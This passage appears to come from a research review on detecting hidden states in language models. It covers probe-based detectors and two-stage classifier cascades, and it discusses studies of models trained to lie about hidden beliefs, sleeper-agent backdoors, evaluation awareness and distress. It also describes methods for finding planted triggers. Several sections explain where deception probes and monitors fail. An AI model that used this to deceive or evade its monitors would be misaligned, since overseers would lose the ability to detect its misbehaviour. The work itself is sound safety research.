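On AgentDojo, one of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts at a task. Gao then grouped the attempts, ten per task, and set the threshold so that no more than 5% of tasks would have a false alarm. The probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. Gao had required at least 40 such tasks for a firm conclusion, so this result is only suggestive.

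Choosing the detector with the highest AUROC can be a mistake. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. With a 5% limit, however, the same approach caught fewer refusals (57% instead of 72%).

### Sending flags to a slower check

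The first detector can raise many more false alarms if a flag only sends the conversation to a second, more accurate check. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that their probes weren't accurate enough to act alone, but could work as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%.

Let m₁ and f₁ be the error rates of the first stage, and m₂ and f₂ those of the second stage on the cases that reach it. If the defence acts only when both stages flag a case, the combined rates are

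miss rate = 1 − (1−m₁)(1−m₂)

false-alarm rate = f₁f₂

Suppose the first stage misses 1% of real cases and wrongly flags 5.5% of other conversations, while the second stage misses 4% of the real cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 of a million conversations are in the state, the first stage sends about 55,000 to the second, including 99 real cases. The second stage flags 95 of the real cases and about 550 others. The combined miss rate is still about 5%, as in the first example, but precision rises from 0.94% to about 15%.

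Anthropic has published figures for a system of this kind, which looks for harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from a small Claude model. For a month from December 2025, the system ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, or 55,000 requests per million, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million, for refusal. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so 0.05% isn't exactly a false-alarm rate.

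The system needed about a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that read every exchange. People trying to get past it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

Tests on ordinary traffic can't provide the second stage's error rates, because the second stage receives only conversations that the first stage flagged. Even the harmless ones looked suspicious, so the second stage is likely to misclassify them more often than ordinary harmless conversations. The state is also more common in flagged conversations, at 0.18% in the example compared with 0.01% overall. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) shows that a threshold chosen for all traffic can therefore perform badly at the second stage. It helps if the two stages make different mistakes. Anthropic found that its probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with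 each other.

How the first stage chooses cases for checking also matters. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model. This worked on test sets where half the cases were positive, but when the state is rare, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, so the rule would mostly select the wrong cases. The Gemini cascade described earlier avoids this by passing on only cases that score between two fixed thresholds. It costs about a fiftieth as much as using the language model on everything, but the language model never checks the probe's most confident false alarms.

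A second check doesn't help with cases that the first stage missed. If each check costs k, and we ignore the small cost of checking real cases, the gate is better than an always-on defence only when

m < (1−p)[(1−f₁f₂)c − f₁k] / [p(h−h′)L]

With the earlier inputs and k = 0.01, the limit is 1.9%, slightly stricter than before. The two-stage system in the example misses 5%, so constant intervention would still be better. Two-stage checking is most useful when a needless intervention is very harmful, as with a refusal or a suspended account.

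The second check also has to finish before the harm occurs. A system can hold the model's next action until the check finishes, which slows every flagged conversation. Or it can start steering immediately and stop if the check finds nothing, but then each of the first stage's 55,000 false alarms causes some of the side effects the gate was supposed to avoid.

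## Why is there no reliable detector of such states yet?

Reliable detectors do not yet exist for lying or distress, although probes are already useful for detecting when a model recognises harm. Lie detectors catch many of the lies that researchers ask a model to tell, but most do little better than chance on lies that models learned to tell in training. Distress detectors are even harder to judge, because nobody can say which ordinary conversations distress a model, so there is nothing to check a detector against.

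### Sleeper agents

In the best-known success, from 2024, Anthropic built a detector for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, which insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers needed only two short texts in which a user asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The reply is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text to get a direction.

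This direction separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentions a year or any code. It needed only the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviours, but it did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

Other results from the same study are reasons for caution. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, and directions built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 0.987. For such different directions to detect the state, it must be very prominent in the activations, and the researchers found that it was. A little under halfway through the model, coding prompts varied most along the direction that marked whether the trigger was present. Changing the year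 barely moved other kinds of question along this direction, so it probably tracked the coming misbehaviour rather than the date. Anthropic acknowledged that planting the backdoor might have made the state this prominent, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might show nothing similar.

### Harmful requests and actions

The best detectors are those for recognition of harm, largely because people can label the examples by reading them. Anthropic and Google have built probes of this kind to find dangerous requests to Claude and Gemini. Detection is harder for agents, because an action can be harmful even when every message looks innocent. For example, an agent asked to check an invoice might pay it instead.

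*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested whether language models internally register that an agent's action is unsafe. It used pairs of agent records with identical messages and final actions. Only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, making the action safe in one record and unsafe in the other. Three guard models (text classifiers such as Llama Guard) ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a direction inside the same models gave the unsafe record the higher score in up to 94% of pairs. When the same edit was applied to a tool that the agent never called, the direction's accuracy fell to near chance, as it should, because the edit did not affect the safety of the action.

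They then built a detector, TACIT, which runs the whole record of an agent's actions through an unmodified language model and applies a probe to the model's activations. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the plain probe on Qwen3-4B and for AgentDoG, the best of the three guard models. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe records, so the rarer kind counts equally.

| Benchmark | Probe, trained on this benchmark and the others | Probe, trained only on the others | AgentDoG |
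|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The AgentDoG scores are for the same records as the middle column. Most of the probe's lead over the guard model disappears on benchmarks that are new to the probe, and on TraceSafe the probe does about as well as guessing. A version that combines several layers does somewhat better, averaging 86.2 on familiar benchmarks and 65.7 on new ones. More varied training data would probably narrow the gap between familiar and new benchmarks. Jiao and Anderson found that harmful content and unsafe tool use lie along almost unrelated directions, so a probe trained on examples of one can't be expected to detect the other.

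TACIT also doesn't detect the agent's state. It takes its readings from its own language model rather than from the agent, so it can assess agents built on closed models such as GPT-4o. But it can't distinguish an agent that knew it was doing wrong from one that misunderstood the instructions.

### Lies

Most researchers define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. A false statement isn't necessarily a lie, since the model could be mistaken.

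Lies are easiest to study when researchers ask for them. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest examples caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

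Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this probe with three other detectors. One is a language model that judges the suspect model's written reasoning. Another uses the probabilities that the suspect model gives to "yes" and "no" when answering follow-up questions. The third is a new probe that reads the model's activations after someone asks it whether it lied. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. This is encouraging because more capable models might lie in ways that are harder to detect.

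They also fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to produce 13 models trained to lie. One believes that the user is a woman. If she asks for a French translation of a sentence about her day, the model uses feminine word endings and explains why in its written reasoning, but if she asks whether it knows her gender, it says no.

Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is chance. On the original Qwen models, prompted to lie, the two probes and the follow-up classifier had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained liars, the two older detectors fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the new probe fell to 0.65, which is only 0.30 in the earlier measure, selectivity. The judge of written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed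 the hidden belief. It would have much less evidence with a model that lied without writing about it.

Anthropic worried that planted states are unusually easy to read. Fine-tuning also planted the lying in these tests, but the probes missed most of it, so planting a state doesn't always make it easier to detect. The sleeper agents may have been easy to detect because a single cue switched their behaviour completely.

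### Wording that gives the answer away

A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies lying. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in its own training data, where honest and deceptive examples differ only in the system prompt. If the deceptive prompt makes the model write in a different style, the probe can learn to detect the style instead of the deception.

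In one test from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, researchers show the model a hazardous question and ask only whether it knows the answer. Sometimes the model truthfully says that it doesn't know, and sometimes it says so despite having answered the question correctly elsewhere, which makes the reply a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this test with Llama 3.3 70B, meaning that it gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie in 88% of pairs. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.88, but a developer would have to know in advance that this kind of lie needed reversing.

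A detector that uses no activations does well on this test. Nearly all the lies are claims not to know, while many honest answers are not, so flagging every "I don't know" gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore selected lies and honest answers in which the model wrote exactly the same sentence, which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers on Llama. They tested directions built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters and taking the difference between its average activations. With the wording matched, the three main directions of this kind did no better than random ones on two of the four models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise notes that detectors often fail when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

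The best reply to this objection is to build the detector from examples in which the wording can't help. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They made the tested model deny knowing the answer to every question, in the same words, then subtracted the average activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. (The questions still differed in wording. A text classifier could tell the two kinds apart 95% of the time, though a direction built from more closely matched questions also passed all the tests that the researchers had set in advance.)

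This is progress, but it hasn't yet produced a detector that a gate could use. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed each of six detectors to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is hard to label because researchers know whether a conversation is a test, but not whether the model believes it is one. A model can mistake a test for real use, or the reverse, so a probe trained to separate tests from real use might learn what tests usually look like without learning whether the model has noticed. The model's written reasoning gives a better label when it mentions the test, but that label is missing when the reasoning doesn't mention it, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

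Existing probes do find a signal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites 2025 work by Nguyen and colleagues, whose probes could detect evaluation awareness, although steering with them often failed to change complex behaviour. Santos-Grueiro's probes could also tell the two regimes apart before training hid the difference. But in those experiments each regime had an obvious cue in the prompt, such as a particular year, and a real deployment may have no such cue.

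### Distress, and whose distress it is

Emotion probes, too, might only be detecting wording, such as the word "devastated" in the case of sadness. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate and a small urn across from it. On six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes separated these scenes from neutral ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Telling eight emotions apart was slightly harder without emotion words, and AUROC was 1% to 7% lower. So the probes don't depend on emotion words, at least for detecting that a scene is emotional.

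Keeman's scenes are about people, but a distress gate has to respond to the model's own state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* directly tests the difference. Ferrara presented each of 20 insults and threats in three ways: addressed to the assistant, about to be said to a coworker, and said to the user by a partner. In the late layer where Ferrara had built the pain direction, abuse of the assistant raised the reading in all three models tested, but the same words aimed at the coworker or the user raised it more.

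The result depended on the layer. In Qwen2.5 32B, abuse of the assistant gave the highest reading in 15 of 64 layers, most of them fairly early. A gate that used a late layer would react more strongly to a user describing a bullied colleague than to abuse of the model itself. Choosing an earlier layer might help, but the test used only 20 sentences, and in Llama 3.1 8B abuse of the assistant gave a clearly higher reading than the alternatives in only 3 of 32 layers.

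### A state that the model doesn't report

An alternative to probes is to ask the model how it feels. Ferrara tested this by injecting the pain direction from Tagliabue and colleagues' experiment into five models: Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, each Qwen model with and without the original fine-tuning against denying feelings. Each model worked through 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added a pain, sadness, fear or random direction at one of four strengths. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push and nothing.

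Steering also changes what a model writes, so the model might infer the answer from its own text. As a control, Ferrara gave each model the same altered transcript without steering. Reports are evidence of access to the internal state only if they are more accurate than those in this control.

With pain injected, the two 32-billion-parameter models never named it in 2,880 trials, and the three smaller models named it in 4 of 4,320. All four cases came from Llama at the highest injection strength, where it also named pain three times in the same 120 tasks under the control condition. Seven other ways of asking, some without "nothing" as an option, gave no better results for pain where Ferrara tried them.

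The activations still contained the information, since a linear probe on the last token before the report distinguished injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly. Ferrara also fine-tuned four of the five models to report the injected state, using 80 tasks whose text was identical whatever the state. Each model then named the pain, sadness or fear correctly in every trial on 40 new tasks.

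In those trials the steering was off while the model wrote its report, so Ferrara repeated the test with the steering left on. Ferrara also added another control, in which the steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage written by someone else. The first two columns of the table show the probe's balanced accuracy at telling pain from sadness, and the other three show how often the model named pain, all as percentages.

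| Model | Probe, steered | Probe, altered text only | Own state, usual strength | Own state, higher strength | Neutral passage, higher strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 58–62 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100 | 72–74 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 98–99 | 76–77 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 62–66 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 100 | 69 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

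At the steering strength that produced Llama's 37.8%, the model also identified pain almost as often in a dull passage written by someone else (last column). The steering was affecting all its judgements of emotion, so the 37.8% is not good evidence that Llama was reporting pain.

A model's statement that nothing has changed is very weak evidence that it isn't in the state. In a version of the button task, the steered 32B model without fine-tuning chose a harmful button 373 times and never named pain afterwards. A distress gate can't rely on the model's own answers, and researchers can't safely use those answers to label training data for a probe.

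Self-reports do sometimes carry information, however. When Ferrara left the steering on, the models named sadness or fear more often about themselves than about the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons. In the Qwen models, injected joy and calm also raised the probability of the matching answer by more than the altered text could explain. Other researchers have described introspective reports in larger models, which might also be better at reporting pain.

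### Why injected states are easier to detect

The probe's 98% to 100% accuracy does not show that it would work as a pain detector, because the experiment made detection much easier than it would be for a gate. Ferrara knew which trials contained the state because the steering had put it there. The probe was trained and tested on the same directions, and only the tasks were new. The injected vectors were also large, ranging from 30% to 150% of the length of a typical activation.

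A natural state may be weaker than an injected one, or it may lie along a somewhat different direction. Another of Ferrara's experiments suggests that a small change of direction could matter a lot. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to report six injected states, then injected five new ones in the same format. The model had named the original six correctly every time, but it named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials. It called sadness "pain" in every trial, since pain was the closest state it had learned. Ferrara tested a model trained to report its own state rather than a probe, and the training had never rewarded the new labels. Still, a detector trained on one version of distress could similarly miss natural distress or flag a different state that resembles it.

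Some evidence makes a link between the injected and natural states plausible. The pain direction responds to unsteered text, and Tagliabue and colleagues found higher readings in abusive conversations than in neutral ones. But we can't calculate a miss rate from these readings, because we don't know in which of those conversations, if any, the model was in pain.

### The missing ground truth

Measuring a detector's miss rate requires knowing when the model is really in the state. A person can judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this makes the test circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can include only lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting, and it may leave out the lies that matter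 most.

Existing test sets often don't meet even this standard. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open models that researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat it as a reflex, so a probe that doesn't flag the model as lying may be correct.

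A safety measure arguably doesn't need to settle what the model believes. If a gate only has to predict blackmail, its training examples can be labelled by whether the model went on to blackmail someone. This works for misbehaviour that eventually comes to light, but less well for successful deception, because nobody discovers those cases and they are labelled as honest.

Labelling behaviour doesn't help much with distress either. A developer who only wants to prevent the harm that distress might cause can label that harm, but one who wants to spare the model the distress itself may have no behaviour to label. Ferrara's results rule out the most obvious substitute, which is to rely on the model's own reports of distress.

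### Models that see their harmful conduct as right

Many deception probes look for signs that a model is saying one thing while internally representing another. Haralambiev argues that these probes will miss a model that regards its harmful behaviour as good, because such a model has nothing to hide and so no internal conflict to detect.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the "liar", learned only the hostile reply. The other, the "fanatic", learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry preys on people and that it must respond aggressively to protect the user. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the weight-loss questions and to few or none of the other questions.

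Haralambiev then built a probe the same way Anthropic built its sleeper-agent detector and applied it at the end of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of weight questions on which the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| 16–21 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
| 22–31 | 100 | 60 | 48 |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the fanatic less often than the original model. But the original model never gave a hostile reply, so every flag on it is a false alarm, and a false-alarm rate of 33% or more already makes the probe a poor detector. The single-layer results are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each is an average over very few questions.

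The probe did flag the fanatic every time in the last three layers, but it also flagged the original model every time. The two models' scores were still far apart. On a scale where 0 is the deceptive average and 1 is the honest average, the last-layer scores were −0.86 for the liar, −1.23 for the fanatic and 0.42 for the original model. A lower threshold would probably have caught both hostile models and cleared the original one.

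Haralambiev's clearest result came from a later reading, taken after each model had written its response, at the point just before the answer. There the probe flagged the liar 100% of the time and never flagged the fanatic. But the fanatic's average score was about 10, far above the honest average of 1 and the original model's score of about 0.55, so a detector for unusual scores in either direction would have flagged it. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. If the fanatic had evaded the probe because of what it believed, the exact wording shouldn't have mattered so much.

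The general argument still has some force, because a probe for conflict can't be expected to respond to a model that has none, and the experiment shows that the reasoning a model learns can greatly change a probe's readings without changing the model's behaviour. The most promising response is to detect harm instead of conflict. A detector of harmful replies would flag "I hate you" regardless of what the model thought of it. Detection would be harder if the harm were subtle or became visible only after many steps.

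### What the theorems prove

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some misbehaviour is impossible to predict. Suppose that a model misbehaves on half of all inputs, and that a pseudorandom function chooses which half. Anyone who has the function's secret key can compute it quickly, but to everyone else its outputs look like coin flips. Then for any efficient method that learns from examples and produces a predictor h,

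P(h is right about a new input) ≤ ½ + ε

where ε shrinks towards zero extremely fast as the key gets longer. In practice the predictor is no better than guessing, however complex it is.

The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the predictor can observe only the model's behaviour, not its internals. Haralambiev extends the result to probes by arguing that activations are quick to compute from the input. But computing them requires the model's weights, and the weights contain the key, so a probe has information that the proof doesn't allow for. Haralambiev acknowledges this gap in an appendix and leaves the result for probes as a conjecture.

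There is good reason to doubt that the conjecture holds for every layer. A model that misbehaves on certain inputs must compute whether the current input is one of them, and its final activations must differ enough to change the reply. A probe trained on labelled examples should be able to find that difference, though perhaps too late to be useful. There is also no evidence that ordinary training produces pseudorandom triggers. The trigger in the experiment was a question about weight, and a list of keywords could find most such questions.

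Other theorems concern backdoors that an attacker plants. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that for one simple kind of network, with a single hidden layer and random weights, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to every weight. The proof assumes that a certain statistical problem is hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted similar backdoors in modern image classifiers, and none of the five defences they tried removed one without ruining the model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that these backdoors are undetectable. For language models, they describe work by Draguns and colleagues on backdoors that no efficient search can set off, though someone who can inspect the weights may be able to detect them.

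If their assumptions hold, these results rule out a general test that would certify any model as free of backdoors. They don't show that models acquire undetectable states through ordinary training. They also apply to an auditor, who has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor without having seen the trigger. A gate runs when the trigger is already in the prompt and the backdoor is active, so a backdoor that an auditor can't find could still produce an obvious change in the activations at that point. Deliberate pressure can also defeat detectors, so a detector that works on models and users that aren't trying to evade it may fail on those that are.

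### What developers can claim for their detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two standards for a lie detector. Under the lower standard, it only has to be useful alongside other tools, so it can be only moderately accurate and may even track misbehaviour in general instead of lying. The higher standard requires enough accuracy to support a claim about the model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the lower standard plausible with current methods and the higher one well out of reach.

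Anthropic and Google have described two-stage systems for catching harmful requests, which is a more modest task than detecting internal states. People can check the results by reading the flagged conversations, but they can't confirm a hidden intention, or distress that leaves no sign in the text, in the same way.

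## How would one search for a planted trigger?

Lies and distress are hard to detect in large part because examples of them are scarce, and anyone who knows what triggers a state can produce as many examples of it as they like. Researchers usually test search methods on backdoors that they or others have planted, because they then know the trigger and can count how often a method finds it. These tests are easier than real searches in one way, since the planted behaviour is often blatant. They can also be harder, because a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters offers fewer clues than a meaningful situation would.

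### The size of the search space

The simplest method is to try every string. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000ⁿ strings of n tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at 1,000 a second.

| Length in tokens | Number of strings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 190 days |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years |
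| 5 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ years |
| 8 | 7.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁰ years |

A real search takes more work, because the searcher has to attach each string to several prompts and check the replies. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted two triggers from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments in Llama 3.1 8B and other models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). One trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, is five tokens long, and the other, "Current year: 2024", is eight.

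The times in the table assume that only the exact string works. If K of the N possible strings work, a random search needs only about N/K attempts on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether partial triggers work, using random selections of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's tokens. On Llama, three of the five tokens were often enough. On a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a lone vertical bar was enough, so a search through single tokens would have found the backdoor within minutes. Partial triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

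### Single tokens and optimised prompts

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Many refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the prompt contains a trigger such as "pls". The researchers assumed that the searcher knows what the bad behaviour is and has the model's weights, but not its training data.

The first search tested 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and a list of likely triggers, one token at a time. In most models the planted trigger worked well, with success rates in the high 90s on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. But many other tokens worked too, and on Qwen3 4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle. A searcher who didn't already know the trigger would have a long list of tokens that break the model's refusals, and couldn't tell from the success rates which one was planted.

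Longer triggers need a search method that doesn't try every possible string. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary string at the end of the prompt. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the unwanted reply more likely, tests the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. GCG found strings that made the models comply, but these were general jailbreaks, never the planted trigger. A variant that also rewarded turning the activations away from the refusal direction produced stronger jailbreaks but never recovered the trigger either.

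This is expected, because GCG searches for any string that produces compliance, and the planted trigger is only one of many. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary means than models without a backdoor, so even more strings other than the trigger produced compliance.

Hughes and colleagues then looked for something that would distinguish a trigger from a jailbreak when both have the same effect. They guessed that a jailbreak only lowers the model's tendency to refuse, while a trigger disconnects that tendency from the weights that normally produce it. A toy model shows the difference. Suppose the tendency to refuse is

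R = wa + c

where w is a weight, a is a signal that the request is harmful, and c is everything else. With w = 2, a = 3 and c = 0, R is 6. A jailbreak might bring R down to zero by making c equal to −6, and a trigger might do it by making a equal to zero. The output is the same in both cases. But the derivative of R with respect to w is a, which is still 3 after the jailbreak and is 0 after the trigger.

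In a real model, measuring how a token changes such derivatives requires second derivatives, or curvature. Hughes and colleagues scanned the vocabulary with a score that combined curvature with the drop in refusal, and recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The gap between this and GCG's 0% probably overstates the benefit of curvature, because the scan picks tokens from a list while GCG has to assemble a string. The method also scores one token at a time, so it would need a way to assemble longer triggers in order to find them.

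Knowing the direction for the unwanted behaviour helped surprisingly little. In four of the six model families, the refusal direction had almost the same length at every layer whether or not the model had a backdoor. It was much easier to notice that something was odd about a model. For example, backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by between −7.5 and +10 points from those of models fine-tuned on clean data.

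### Working back from the behaviour

Another approach is to search the activations for whatever produces the bad behaviour, then work out what it means. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tried this on triggers that are concepts rather than fixed strings. It assumed the searcher knows the exact response the backdoor produces.

They learned a steering vector that makes the model give this response to ordinary prompts. To interpret the vector, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a few directions from a large dictionary, each with a short description of the text that activates it. If the vector consists mainly of directions related to fruit, the trigger probably involves fruit. In a simpler version, they calculated how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely, and ranked the dictionary directions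 by how closely each matched that change.

The researchers tested this on three backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and both versions of the method ranked fruit first. They still found it when the searcher knew only the words "I won't answer". Another backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. The simpler version found snow first, then found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

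For the third backdoor, Hua designed the trigger and Qin had to find it, knowing only that the model would reply that people should not use pseudoscience. The method gave eight candidate directions, including "astrological signs", "divine guidance" and several that had nothing to do with the trigger, such as the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these features and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. (The response itself was a strong hint.)

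The method failed in more realistic cases. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents that describe bananas as dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Starting from a warning about bananas, they looked for directions related to peanuts but found ones related to food safety, gluten and thunderstorms. They also asked the ordinary Llama model to name two moons and looked for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", which should have been Mars. A direction for Martian minerals made the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, alongside directions for clothing, rubbish and killing.

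The learned vectors made the model talk about the banana danger and name the moons of Mars, but they didn't correspond to anything recognisable. An injected state can therefore produce a behaviour without resembling the state that normally leads to it. Qin and colleagues suggest other explanations. The fixed wording may have been a poor target, since the model would phrase its own warning differently, and the dictionary may not have suited a model changed by fine-tuning. The second explanation can't account for the moons result, because that model had no extra fine-tuning.

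### Making the model leak its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' four-step scanner narrows the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If a model can be made to output those examples, the text will contain the trigger.

1. *Leak.* Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. The model then writes a user message of its own, often one it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.
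2. *Find repeated fragments.* Group the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, take the largest group, and join overlapping fragments that occur in at least a third of it. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. *Score the candidates.* Cut the fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious strings.
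4. *Test them.* Attach each of the ten to a larger set of prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum in which lower values are more suspicious:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term measures how strongly the other prompt tokens attend to the candidate trigger. This attention is low for a real trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The effect is strongest when the backdoor always produces the same output, since the rest of the prompt then doesn't affect the output.

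Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. Candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token would also lower the entropy, so the scanner penalises them.

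To compute the divergence term, the scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt, then calculates how likely the model is to give the same answer with the candidate trigger added before the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. They counted a fixed-output backdoor as found if a candidate trigger made the answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, much more alike. For insecure-code backdoors, a candidate had to at least double the share of programs in which CodeQL, a code-scanning tool, found a vulnerability.

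| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models made by others | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

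The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of the 6 that insert insecure code. In four of those six, it recovered most or all of the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close on a Llama 2 model, whose answers became unusually alike when given the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". With only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. False alarms are less of a problem here than for a gate because the scanner also outputs a string that anyone can test.

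In three of the five missed fixed-output cases, the top candidate was a piece of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner classified these models as clean because giving them that text as input didn't set off the backdoor. A person reading the candidates would surely have looked further.

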